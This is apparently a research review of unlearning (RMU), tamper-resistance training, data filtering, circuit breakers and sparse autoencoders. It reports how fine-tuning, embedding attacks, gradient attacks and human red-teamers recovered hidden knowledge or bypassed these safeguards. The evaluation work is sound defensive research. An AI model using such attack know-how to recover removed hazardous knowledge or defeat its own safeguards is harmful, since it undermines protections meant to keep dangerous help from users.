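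The first version of the method, called CUT, pushed the model's activity on dangerous text in a "novice" direction. Li, Pan and colleagues found this direction by comparing the model's activity when told it was a novice in a dangerous subject with its activity when told it was an expert. On Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.5% to 57.0%. RMU, which used a random direction instead, gave almost the same results in a later test on the same model, with falls from 64.4% to 29.9% and from 58.1% to 57.1%. This suggests that the novice direction contributed little, although the comparison wasn't a controlled ablation. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives CUT and RMU as two names for one method, so a reader relying on the names could miss the change.

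Li, Pan and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that the knowledge was gone. Linear classifiers trained on the model's internal activity did barely better than guessing, and the gradient attack GCG failed to extract answers in 2,500 steps, although it needed fewer than 50 on the original model. They concluded that the method did not "merely mask or hide the information superficially". But they ran GCG on only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The classifiers and GCG also both rely on internal activity, which RMU fills with noise. This noise can defeat standard GCG even when the knowledge is still there, much as gradient masking can defeat gradient attacks on image classifiers.

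### Removing knowledge or hiding it

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference between removing knowledge and hiding it by using facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed this fact if the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance variation, had the true answer been 1949. In symbols,

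*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0,

where *Y* is the answer, *U*(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can check this condition directly, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They took facts that a model knew, chosen so that knowing some would give little help in guessing the rest, and divided them into five groups of 157. They applied unlearning to all five groups, retrained the model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. The retraining shouldn't have taught the model anything about the fifth group, so any knowledge that came back must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

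They tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. For knowledge from the model's original training, the unlearned model always regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This ratio somewhat overstates the attack's success because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a model that had forgotten everything would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% here means an accuracy of 53%, about four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

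Deeb and Roger also used randomly generated birthdays, which no model could have learned in pretraining. Without prior training on these birthdays, a model scored at most 31.2% on the held-out group after retraining, so the retraining itself taught very little. When they fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then applied unlearning, recovery stayed below 35% for two of the three methods, though not for RMU. Testing unlearning on freshly taught facts may therefore make it look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining, which developers usually want to remove.

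A method could pass this test without removing anything, for example by hiding each fact in a different part of the network. The test is also hard to apply to skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared unlearning with ordinary safety training. They took the RMU version of Zephyr-7B and trained two other versions, one with DPO to refuse questions about the same topics and one with negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that makes dangerous answers less likely. If unlearning removes knowledge, its effects should survive attacks that undo refusal training. The table shows accuracy on 1,273 biology questions, with general knowledge in the last row.

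| | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Adding an optimised text to every question | | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| General knowledge, no attack | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

The ten fine-tuning examples came from the retain set, which excludes the dangerous topics, and could hardly have contained the answers to hundreds of questions. Yet the RMU model regained 92% of the accuracy it had lost, compared with 80% for the model trained to refuse. Unlike refusal training, RMU resisted attempts to read answers from the model's intermediate layers, which is consistent with the original classifier tests. But the fine-tuning result shows that this resistance isn't evidence that the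 knowledge had been removed. NPO was the most resistant to fine-tuning, but it lost more general knowledge than RMU.

Li, Pan and colleagues could fairly reply that they designed the method for closed models, whose users can't change the weights. If a company lets customers fine-tune a model, it can apply unlearning after the fine-tuning and before anyone uses the model. The fine-tuning tests therefore refute the claim that the knowledge was gone, but they don't show that a customer could recover it.

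Conversations are a better test of what a customer could do. Li, Han and colleagues, whose testers also held the conversations with Cygnet, applied RMU to Llama-3-8B and rewrote 43 of the biology questions to require written answers. Again using only a chat window, the testers recovered answers to about 11 more of the 43 questions than six automated attacks combined, and about 17 more than the best single attack. They spent 240 hours and found it harder than getting ordinary harmful answers, probably because they weren't trained in biosecurity. The sample is small, but the testers recovered some of the knowledge even within the threat model that RMU was designed for.

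Later researchers have kept the idea and tried to repair it. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) replaces RMU's indiscriminate push on the model's internal activity with one aimed at particular features. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that retraining easily reverses changes to the most prominent components of that activity but largely preserves changes to minor ones, so its method changes both. The paper still describes current unlearning methods as easy to undo. A better loss function may not be enough, because a model may be able to reconstruct lost knowledge from related knowledge it retains, as *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out.

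### Training a model to survive fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so developers of such models need safeguards that survive further training. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed tampering attack resistance (TAR), which simulates an attacker during training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give its objective in roughly this form:

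average over simulated attacks of *L*(attack(θ)) + λ × (loss on harmless text).

Each round starts from the current weights θ, applies several steps of harmful fine-tuning, and measures how harmful the resulting model is (*L*). Training then updates θ so that the model would be less harmful after such an attack. The second term preserves the model's ordinary abilities, and λ sets how much that term counts.

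TAR is adversarial training in which the attacker changes the model's weights instead of an image's pixels. But attacks on image classifiers are held to a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, such as 8/255, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can train it for as long as they like, on any data and with any settings. TAR also averages over the attacks in its training set instead of searching for the worst one, so its protection depends heavily on whether real attacks resemble those.

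Later that year Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published a study of how durable such safeguards are. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that this study and a benchmark by Zora Che and colleagues found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. Kuo and colleagues add that trivial adjustments to the fine-tuning had been enough to defeat safeguards of this kind.

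In *TamperBench*, the broadest test so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering attack on 21 open-weight models, with an automated search over 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness, and counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. This excluded attacks that made a model compliant but too damaged to be useful. The most harmful attack on each of the 21 models scored above 0.74.

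The released TAR model did somewhat better than the same model without TAR, with a worst-case result 0.12 lower. But even before any attack, its accuracy on the test of knowledge and reasoning was about 18%, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

Some defences did help against weaker attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited attacks to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data, a tuned version of the defence Booster lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every version of the two defences they tuned this way scored at least 0.82. Booster might therefore keep a developer who accidentally includes a few harmful examples in fine-tuning data from producing a harmful model, but it wouldn't stop someone deliberately training one.

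Kuo and colleagues tested TAR against simple attacks that require no fine-tuning. On one benchmark, the stronger of their two attacks raised the success rate against TAR from 5% to 26%, compared with 85% on the model without TAR. The attack counted as successful on a request if any of its 96 variants worked, and a single variant chosen at random did no better than a plain request. TAR seems to make this attack harder, but an attacker who has the weights can easily try 96 variants.

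### Filtering the data before training

Fine-tuning can't bring back knowledge a model never had, although it can teach that knowledge from scratch. Developers can therefore try to remove dangerous text from the data before training. This idea had little support in 2024. Li, Pan and colleagues objected that users could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger called the filtering impractical because the datasets are so large.

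O'Brien and colleagues tried data filtering with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. A small classifier then selects which of these to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

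The filtered models did poorly on the WMDP biology questions but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They substantially resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, the longest attack in the study. Their resistance was more than ten times that of the best methods applied after training, which included circuit breakers.

O'Brien and colleagues' result comes from models much weaker than the leading ones, because they stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the biology questions. Three hundred million tokens is also only about 1/1,800 of the original training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even an attack of thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A filtered model can also use dangerous information provided in its prompt or found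 with a search tool. Adding circuit breakers helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents.

Results from 2026 mostly support filtering pretraining data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites recent studies in which undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing other safeguards. One of these studies, by Rathi and Radford, found that filtering reduced unwanted knowledge more in larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

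In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains a model to predict unwanted text badly. They alternated gradient ascent with ordinary training on filtered data from the start, instead of applying it to a finished model. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to restore medical knowledge as after filtering alone. Both methods already existed, so the technique is a recombination. If the result holds for larger models and more dangerous topics, it will also be an advance, because the technique was compared with filtering, the stronger of the two methods.

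### How circuit breakers extend RMU

RMU targets chosen subjects, such as biology, but a model can also do harm that requires no specialised knowledge, such as writing an abusive message. In June 2024 Zou and colleagues applied a similar method to harmful answers in general. Their training data included harmful answers without the requests that would normally prompt them, because a request might have triggered a refusal before the model produced the internal activity they wanted to disrupt.

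They considered using RMU's loss, with its fixed random target, but found that the length of the random vector needed a lot of tuning. Their preferred version, representation rerouting, has no target. For harmful text, the loss is

max(0, cos(*h*(*t*), *h*₀(*t*))),

where *h* is the new model's activity and *h*₀ is the original model's, as before. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training therefore turns the activity away from its original direction and stops once the two are perpendicular. A second term keeps the activity for harmless text close to the original, as in RMU. It starts with no weight and gradually gains as much as the first.

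Zou and colleagues' contribution was arguably to extend RMU from dangerous subjects to harmful answers of any kind, and to replace its random target with a penalty for resembling the original activity. They presented the method as an extension of RMU. Łucki and colleagues later found that random noise was too easy to undo, and recommended the same kind of change.

Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers lowered the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no change in its conversational ability. On Mistral-7B, the average fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. Each average covers nine attacks and one condition with no attack.

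| Condition | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests and six attacks made only of text (average) | 17.8% | 2.4% |
| Attacker writes the start of the model's answer | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attacker alters the numerical form of the input | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Attacker alters the model's internal activity | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The last three attacks account for more than two thirds of the total fall, but nobody could carry them out through a chat window. The first row is more relevant to an ordinary user of a closed model, and it still shows a large improvement, though from a much lower starting point.

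### What later tests found

The first re-test, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, July 2024), repeated the embedding attack. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and this attack changes those numbers directly, by any amount. As with images, such an attack should nearly always succeed, so the original success rates of 9.6% for Llama-3-8B and 15.7% for Mistral-7B were a sign that the original attack was weak.

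Schwinn and Geisler changed the optimiser and the starting text, which raised the attack's success rates to 51.7% and 57.2%. When they collected 20 answers per request and counted a request as a success if any answer succeeded, both rates reached 100%. They checked a sample of the verdicts by hand and found few errors. The result shows that the original test had greatly overstated the protection against this kind of attack. It doesn't show that circuit breakers are worse than other defences, because the improved attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers.

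In August, Li, Han and colleagues tested the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B with people as well as automated attacks. Six automated attacks combined succeeded on 8.3% of 240 requests, which is consistent with the original results for text attacks. People succeeded on 51.7%, and their successful attempts took 14 minutes on average. Cygnet had done better than this model against automated attacks, but people broke Cygnet more often, so the ranking from automated attacks was wrong, at least for these testers.

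Circuit breakers held up better against human testers than the other two defences in the study, which the testers broke 75.4% and 87.9% of the time. But the researchers did not include the unprotected Llama model, so we can't tell how much circuit breakers reduced the testers' success. One tester also complained that the model answered ordinary medical questions with gibberish, though this may have been a complaint about RMU, since the testers sometimes called the model "the virology model". Testing the model on harmless requests about medicine and chemistry would show whether this was a common problem.

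In the 2025 study, adaptive attacks succeeded against all twelve defences. Hossain and colleagues found in 2026 that circuit breakers gave no clear protection against deliberate fine-tuning. Zou and colleagues had never tested the method against fine-tuning, so this result shows a limit on where the method applies more than it contradicts their claims.

### Realistic attackers for closed and open models

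Attackers can usually only send text to a closed model, though some companies also let customers write the start of an answer or fine-tune the model. Persistent human testers and adaptive text attacks are therefore realistic tests of a closed model. Embedding attacks assume more access than that, which Schwinn and Geisler agree is unrealistic for closed models, though they still consider these attacks useful as a check on the evaluation.

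All the attacks described here are realistic against an open model, alone or combined, and the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A claim about open models needs tests in which attackers fine-tune the model, choose their own settings and supply it with documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found that most developers of leading open models don't report any tampering tests. It identified only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before release.

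By these standards, some of the original claims were too strong. RMU did not remove the knowledge it targeted, and people could recover some of it just by talking to the model. Zou and colleagues called circuit breakers independent of the attack, but different attacks had success rates from 8.3% to 100%. The same results count against their claim to have removed the model's ability to produce harmful output.

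Both methods still reduce what an unsophisticated user can get from a model, which matters because most people who try to misuse a chatbot probably won't spend fourteen minutes on each request. RMU's benefit over existing methods is doubtful, because training Zephyr-7B to refuse lowered its score on the dangerous questions just as much. But RMU preserved more general knowledge, which would count as an advance if better-tuned refusal training couldn't match it.

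Circuit breakers have also been useful to later researchers. A successor called CRL made Llama-3-8B somewhat less harmful after fine-tuning on harmless data, with a score of 0.26 against 0.35, though it made no difference against deliberate attacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breakers help when the prompt contains dangerous information, a problem that filtering does not solve. The best-supported part of the original result is the fall from 17.8% to 2.4% for plain requests and known text attacks, and none of the later tests contradicts it.

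## Sparse autoencoders and tests against random baselines

RMU and circuit breakers looked weaker once other people attacked them. A tool meant to show what a model computes has no attacker to withstand, and usually nobody knows the right answer either. If the tool labels part of a model "deception", researchers have no known correct label to compare it with.

Researchers can still test such a tool indirectly. They can run it on artificial data whose structure they chose, replace the parts it supposedly learned with random numbers, or check whether it outperforms simpler methods on a practical task. Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs), one of the most popular interpretability tools of recent years, in all three ways.

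### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each token, the internal activity of Google's small Gemma-2-2B model is a list of 2,304 numbers. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list, with each concept having its own direction in the space of possible activity. The activity at each token would then be a sum of a few of these directions.

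An SAE tries to recover the directions. Write **x** for the activity. An encoder calculates

**z** = *f*(*E***x** + **b**),

and a decoder uses **z** to rebuild the activity:

**x̂** = *D***z** + **c**.

Each entry of **z** is a unit, and each column of *D* is one unit's direction. There are often 16 to 64 times as many units as numbers in **x**, but the function *f* sets most of them to zero. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

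‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of **z**).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes the SAE to use only a few units at a time. A variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the *k* most active units. Researchers then name each unit, usually with a language model's help, after what the texts that activate it have in common.

Researchers hope that each unit will match one concept. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, their chatbot worked the bridge into its answers.

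The mathematics is much older. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a sparse code for photographs of nature, and dictionary learning generalises the idea. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives its objective as

‖**h** − *D***f**‖² + λ‖**f**‖₀,

where the last term counts the nonzero entries of **f**. If we rename **h** and **f**, this is almost the SAE's loss. The SAE replaces the count with a sum, which is easier to optimise, and trains an encoder to produce the code in one step. Andrew Ng described sparse autoencoders in lecture notes in 2011, and a TopK version followed by 2014. Two papers from 2023, led by Hoagy Cunningham and Trenton Bricken, made the method popular for language models.

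This ancestry suggests a weakness, because dictionary learning has a unique solution only under certain conditions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) still cites work on this question. Suppose concept B appears only with concept A. An SAE with one unit for A and one for B needs two active units whenever both concepts appear. An SAE with one unit for A alone and one for the combination never needs more than one. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution, even though its unit labelled "A" is inactive whenever B is present. Researchers call this feature absorption.

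### A test with known answers

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) built artificial activity from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. These directions were the true features, and each example combined about 20 of them. The researchers gave four kinds of SAE exactly 3,200 units and the correct level of sparsity, though nobody knows the correct values for a real model.

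They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 0 for an SAE that does no better than always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect one. To measure recovery, they found the unit closest in direction to each true feature.

When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three architectures (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any unit.

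In a more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature appearances, so an SAE that finds only these still describes much of the data. However, it misses nearly all the rare features, which is a serious gap for anyone looking for unusual behaviour.

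The artificial features appeared independently of one another, unlike real concepts. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best and the others recovered features poorly.

### Random controls on real models

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used null baselines instead. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three controls:

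- The frozen decoder gives every unit a random direction that never changes. Training can still adjust when each unit becomes active.
- The frozen encoder fixes random weights for deciding when a unit is active. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

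If the usual scores show that an SAE has found meaningful features, a trained SAE should beat these controls easily. But the best control for each measure came within 0.03 of the trained SAE. Interpretability was measured by how accurately a language model could use a unit's description to predict which texts activate the unit, and the control scored 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90. On probing, which here means recognising a concept such as sentiment from a single unit, the control scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72. A successful edit changes one fact but not related ones, so the model might say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. On editing, the control scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72.

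These figures don't all come from the same control, however. The table shows the BatchTopK results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

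No control matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder does best at probing but badly at editing. Its directions aren't completely arbitrary, because they were drawn to match the overall spread of the model's real activations.

Only the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE at editing, and it can still learn a good deal. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which lets it turn by about 37 degrees. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of around 0.02, but a 37-degree turn can raise the cosine with any chosen perpendicular direction to 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has essentially no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any unit's starting direction. That rules out an exact match but not a useful partial one. They also tried a stricter limit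 of 0.95, which lowered the editing score only to 0.68, so most of the effect doesn't require a large turn.

The editing test's score is the average of how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The trained SAEs scored only slightly higher, 0.51 on a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and 0.53 on Llama-3-8B, so the controls' similar scores mean little.

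Across both models, trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. Many of the differences that weren't significant could be real but too small to detect with only three training runs per version. Training improves SAEs, but a high score on these measures is weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's real concepts, because a mostly random one can score nearly as high. The researchers describe the result as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

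Another null baseline is to randomise the model instead of the tool. Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. Thomas Heap and colleagues did it for SAEs in 2025 and found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

### Detecting a known concept

An SAE that misses the true features could still be useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* through probing, which means training a small classifier on a model's internal activity. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained some probes on SAE units and others on the raw activity, using logistic regression and four other standard methods.

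To compare the methods fairly, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries every method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test score. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with scarce or unbalanced data either. Validation is unreliable when training data is mislabelled or test data is altered, so in those cases the researchers compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression. The SAE probes did worse on average.

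Bricken and colleagues had reported a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues produced a similar result and explained it. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baseline on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes could use every token and the baseline still read only the last one, they beat it on 19.6%. When both could use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins came from giving the SAE probes tokens that the baseline didn't have.

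Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in March 2025 for a task closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in a user's request. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with about 4,000 requests and tested them on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some test requests looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected SAE probes to generalise better, because a probe that uses a few meaningful units should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

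Instead, a linear probe on the raw activity was nearly perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 on the new data. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) A probe with a single SAE unit couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 units could, but they did worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

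Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than those trained on the original activity. AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on new data, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave basic SAE research lower priority.

This is one task, and an easy one for linear probes. The probes had also benefited from SAEs, which the researchers used to find a flaw in the data. One of the most predictive SAE units seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers fixed this before training the final probes. Kantamneni and colleagues also found flaws in datasets with SAEs, but they could find the same flaws by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

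### Steering a model

SAEs can also change what a model writes, as in the Golden Gate Bridge example. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that scored 0 on any of them got 0 overall.

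Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, fine-tuning with LoRA scored 0.615, and SAEs scored 0.165. SAEs also scored lower than a very simple method (0.239), which takes the model's average activity on texts with the concept, subtracts its average on texts without it, and adds the difference to the model's activity while it writes.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some units had poor labels. When they used labelled examples to choose a better unit for each concept, the SAE's AUC at detecting concepts rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That was close to a linear probe's 0.940 but barely above the 0.914 of a classifier that only counts words. Choosing units this way didn't improve steering, where the score was 0.157.

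Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer the explanation that some units mostly respond to the input, others mostly affect the output, and few do both. For example, amplifying a unit that responds to the word "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". They amplified each unit on a neutral prompt, checked whether its associated words became more likely, and discarded the units that had little effect.

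They report that this made SAE steering two to three times better. The table shows their results on Gemma-2-9B beside the original ones.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (AxBench) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, after discarding weak units | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Much of the improvement appeared before they discarded anything. Better selection raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other, compared with their own rerun. The last row also covers only the concepts whose units passed the test, while the published scores for prompting and LoRA cover all concepts. A fair comparison would score every method on the remaining concepts.

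A second reply has a similar limitation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled units by matching them to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts. Their SAE steering came close to LoRA's published score, though prompting still did better. But LoRA was scored on the original concepts and their SAE steering on new ones. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier.

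These replies show that AxBench underestimated SAEs, probably because of badly chosen units, but not that SAEs are the best way to steer a model. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting is an unfair competitor, since developers train models to follow prompts. Their objection matters for judging how well SAEs describe a model, but not for someone who just wants to control one. Steering with SAEs also still requires testing many values to find the right strength for each unit, so Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, are trying to predict which units will respond. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the usual statistical methods for choosing units are still not the best for steering.

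### Finding concepts nobody specified

The strongest defence of SAEs accepts most of these results. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) points out that in probing and steering, the researcher names the concept in advance. Training a linear probe requires labelled examples of a concept, whereas an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without anyone specifying them first.

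Movva and colleagues looked for features of headlines that predict how many readers engage with them. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the units that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from topic models, from prompting a language model, or from the same procedure without the SAE. Human raters also found them more helpful.

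Developers can use the same approach to audit RLHF data. In another study, Movva and colleagues found that human raters in some RLHF datasets tended to prefer toxic answers and reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer would want to know this before training on those preferences, but might not have thought to test for it.

SAEs can also suggest how a model produces an answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related method to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model's activity.

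An unreliable SAE unit does less harm when researchers use it to generate hypotheses than when they use it for probing or steering, where it directly makes the result worse. After using a unit to identify a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. If the unit was misleading, the test should fail.

This argument is convincing for uses that include such a test. But it doesn't show that the SAE needs to be good, since a frozen control might yield equally useful hypotheses. Running the discovery procedure with the controls of Korznikov and colleagues would settle whether it does. Smith and colleagues still see potential in SAEs for auditing models and investigating mysterious failures.

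### Which claims survive

The most doubtful claim is that SAEs recover the concepts a model actually uses. Accurate reconstruction and readable labels don't establish it, and Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. The claim may still hold for some SAEs, since the TopK result shows that recovery is possible under favourable conditions. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the researchers who ran the 113-task study, says that more ambitious work on SAEs is still reasonable but shouldn't rest on a belief that current ones work well.

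Linear probes and prompts are better defaults for detecting or steering towards a concept that someone can already name. The claim that SAEs can suggest things worth checking still holds, as do particular findings that researchers confirmed by other means, such as the planned rhyme.

The features that SAEs miss matter most for safety. SAEs in the artificial test missed most rare features, and Google DeepMind's SAEs lost information about harmful intent. An auditor who finds no unit for deception therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception. If a paper claims to find such a unit, a reviewer can ask whether a frozen control contains a unit that affects the model's honesty just as much. Each SAE in the sanity checks took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU, so this test is practical at that scale.

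## Transfer to other models and tasks

Version 82, the best attack algorithm in *Claudini*, beat its predecessors on three models and lost to them on two. Anyone who had seen only the three wins would have expected it to win on the other two models as well. Many technique papers test only a few models, so readers have to judge whether the results hold on other models.

### Four kinds of transfer

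A technique can transfer to a model from another family, which usually means a different developer and different pretraining data. It can also transfer to a larger model, a new task or language, or a model trained differently, such as a reasoning model. Success in one kind of transfer is weak evidence of success in the others. For example, the automated researchers' methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but that doesn't show they would work on a reasoning model.

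| What changes | A claim that needs this test |
|---|---|
| Model family | "The method makes language models more honest" |
| Model size | "The method will work on leading models", based on small ones |
| Task or language | "The model is now more honest", based on one set of questions |
| Kind of training | "The method protects chatbots and reasoning models alike" |

Almost every claim needs the third test, because hardly anyone cares about a benchmark for its own sake.

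Testing several models helps less if they are closely related. Five checkpoints of one family share much of their pretraining data, so whatever makes a method work on one of them is probably present in the others. If the results on any two models have a correlation of ρ, then *n* models provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, five models count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2, and no number of extra checkpoints could raise this above 1.25. Two unrelated models would count as 2. Nobody knows ρ in practice, so the formula is only a guide. Families also overlap. R1-Distill-Llama-8B started as Meta's Llama and then learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, so it isn't independent of either.

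### A protocol for testing transfer

Authors should freeze the method, including its settings, prompts and the rule for when to stop training, before they run it on any new model. If they adjust the method after seeing the results, that model has become part of the method's development.

The new models should differ in origin and training. A reasonable minimum is two model families not used to develop the technique, one larger model, and one reasoning model. At least one should initially be bad at the task. *Mirage or Method?* reports that several surprising results in reinforcement learning depend on whether the model could already do the task, measured by whether any of several attempts is correct.

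Authors should report the result for every model and task they tested, including the worst. If a technique changes the scores of four models by 20, 18, 1 and −7 points, the average gain is 8 points, but someone using the fourth model needs to know that its score fell by 7.

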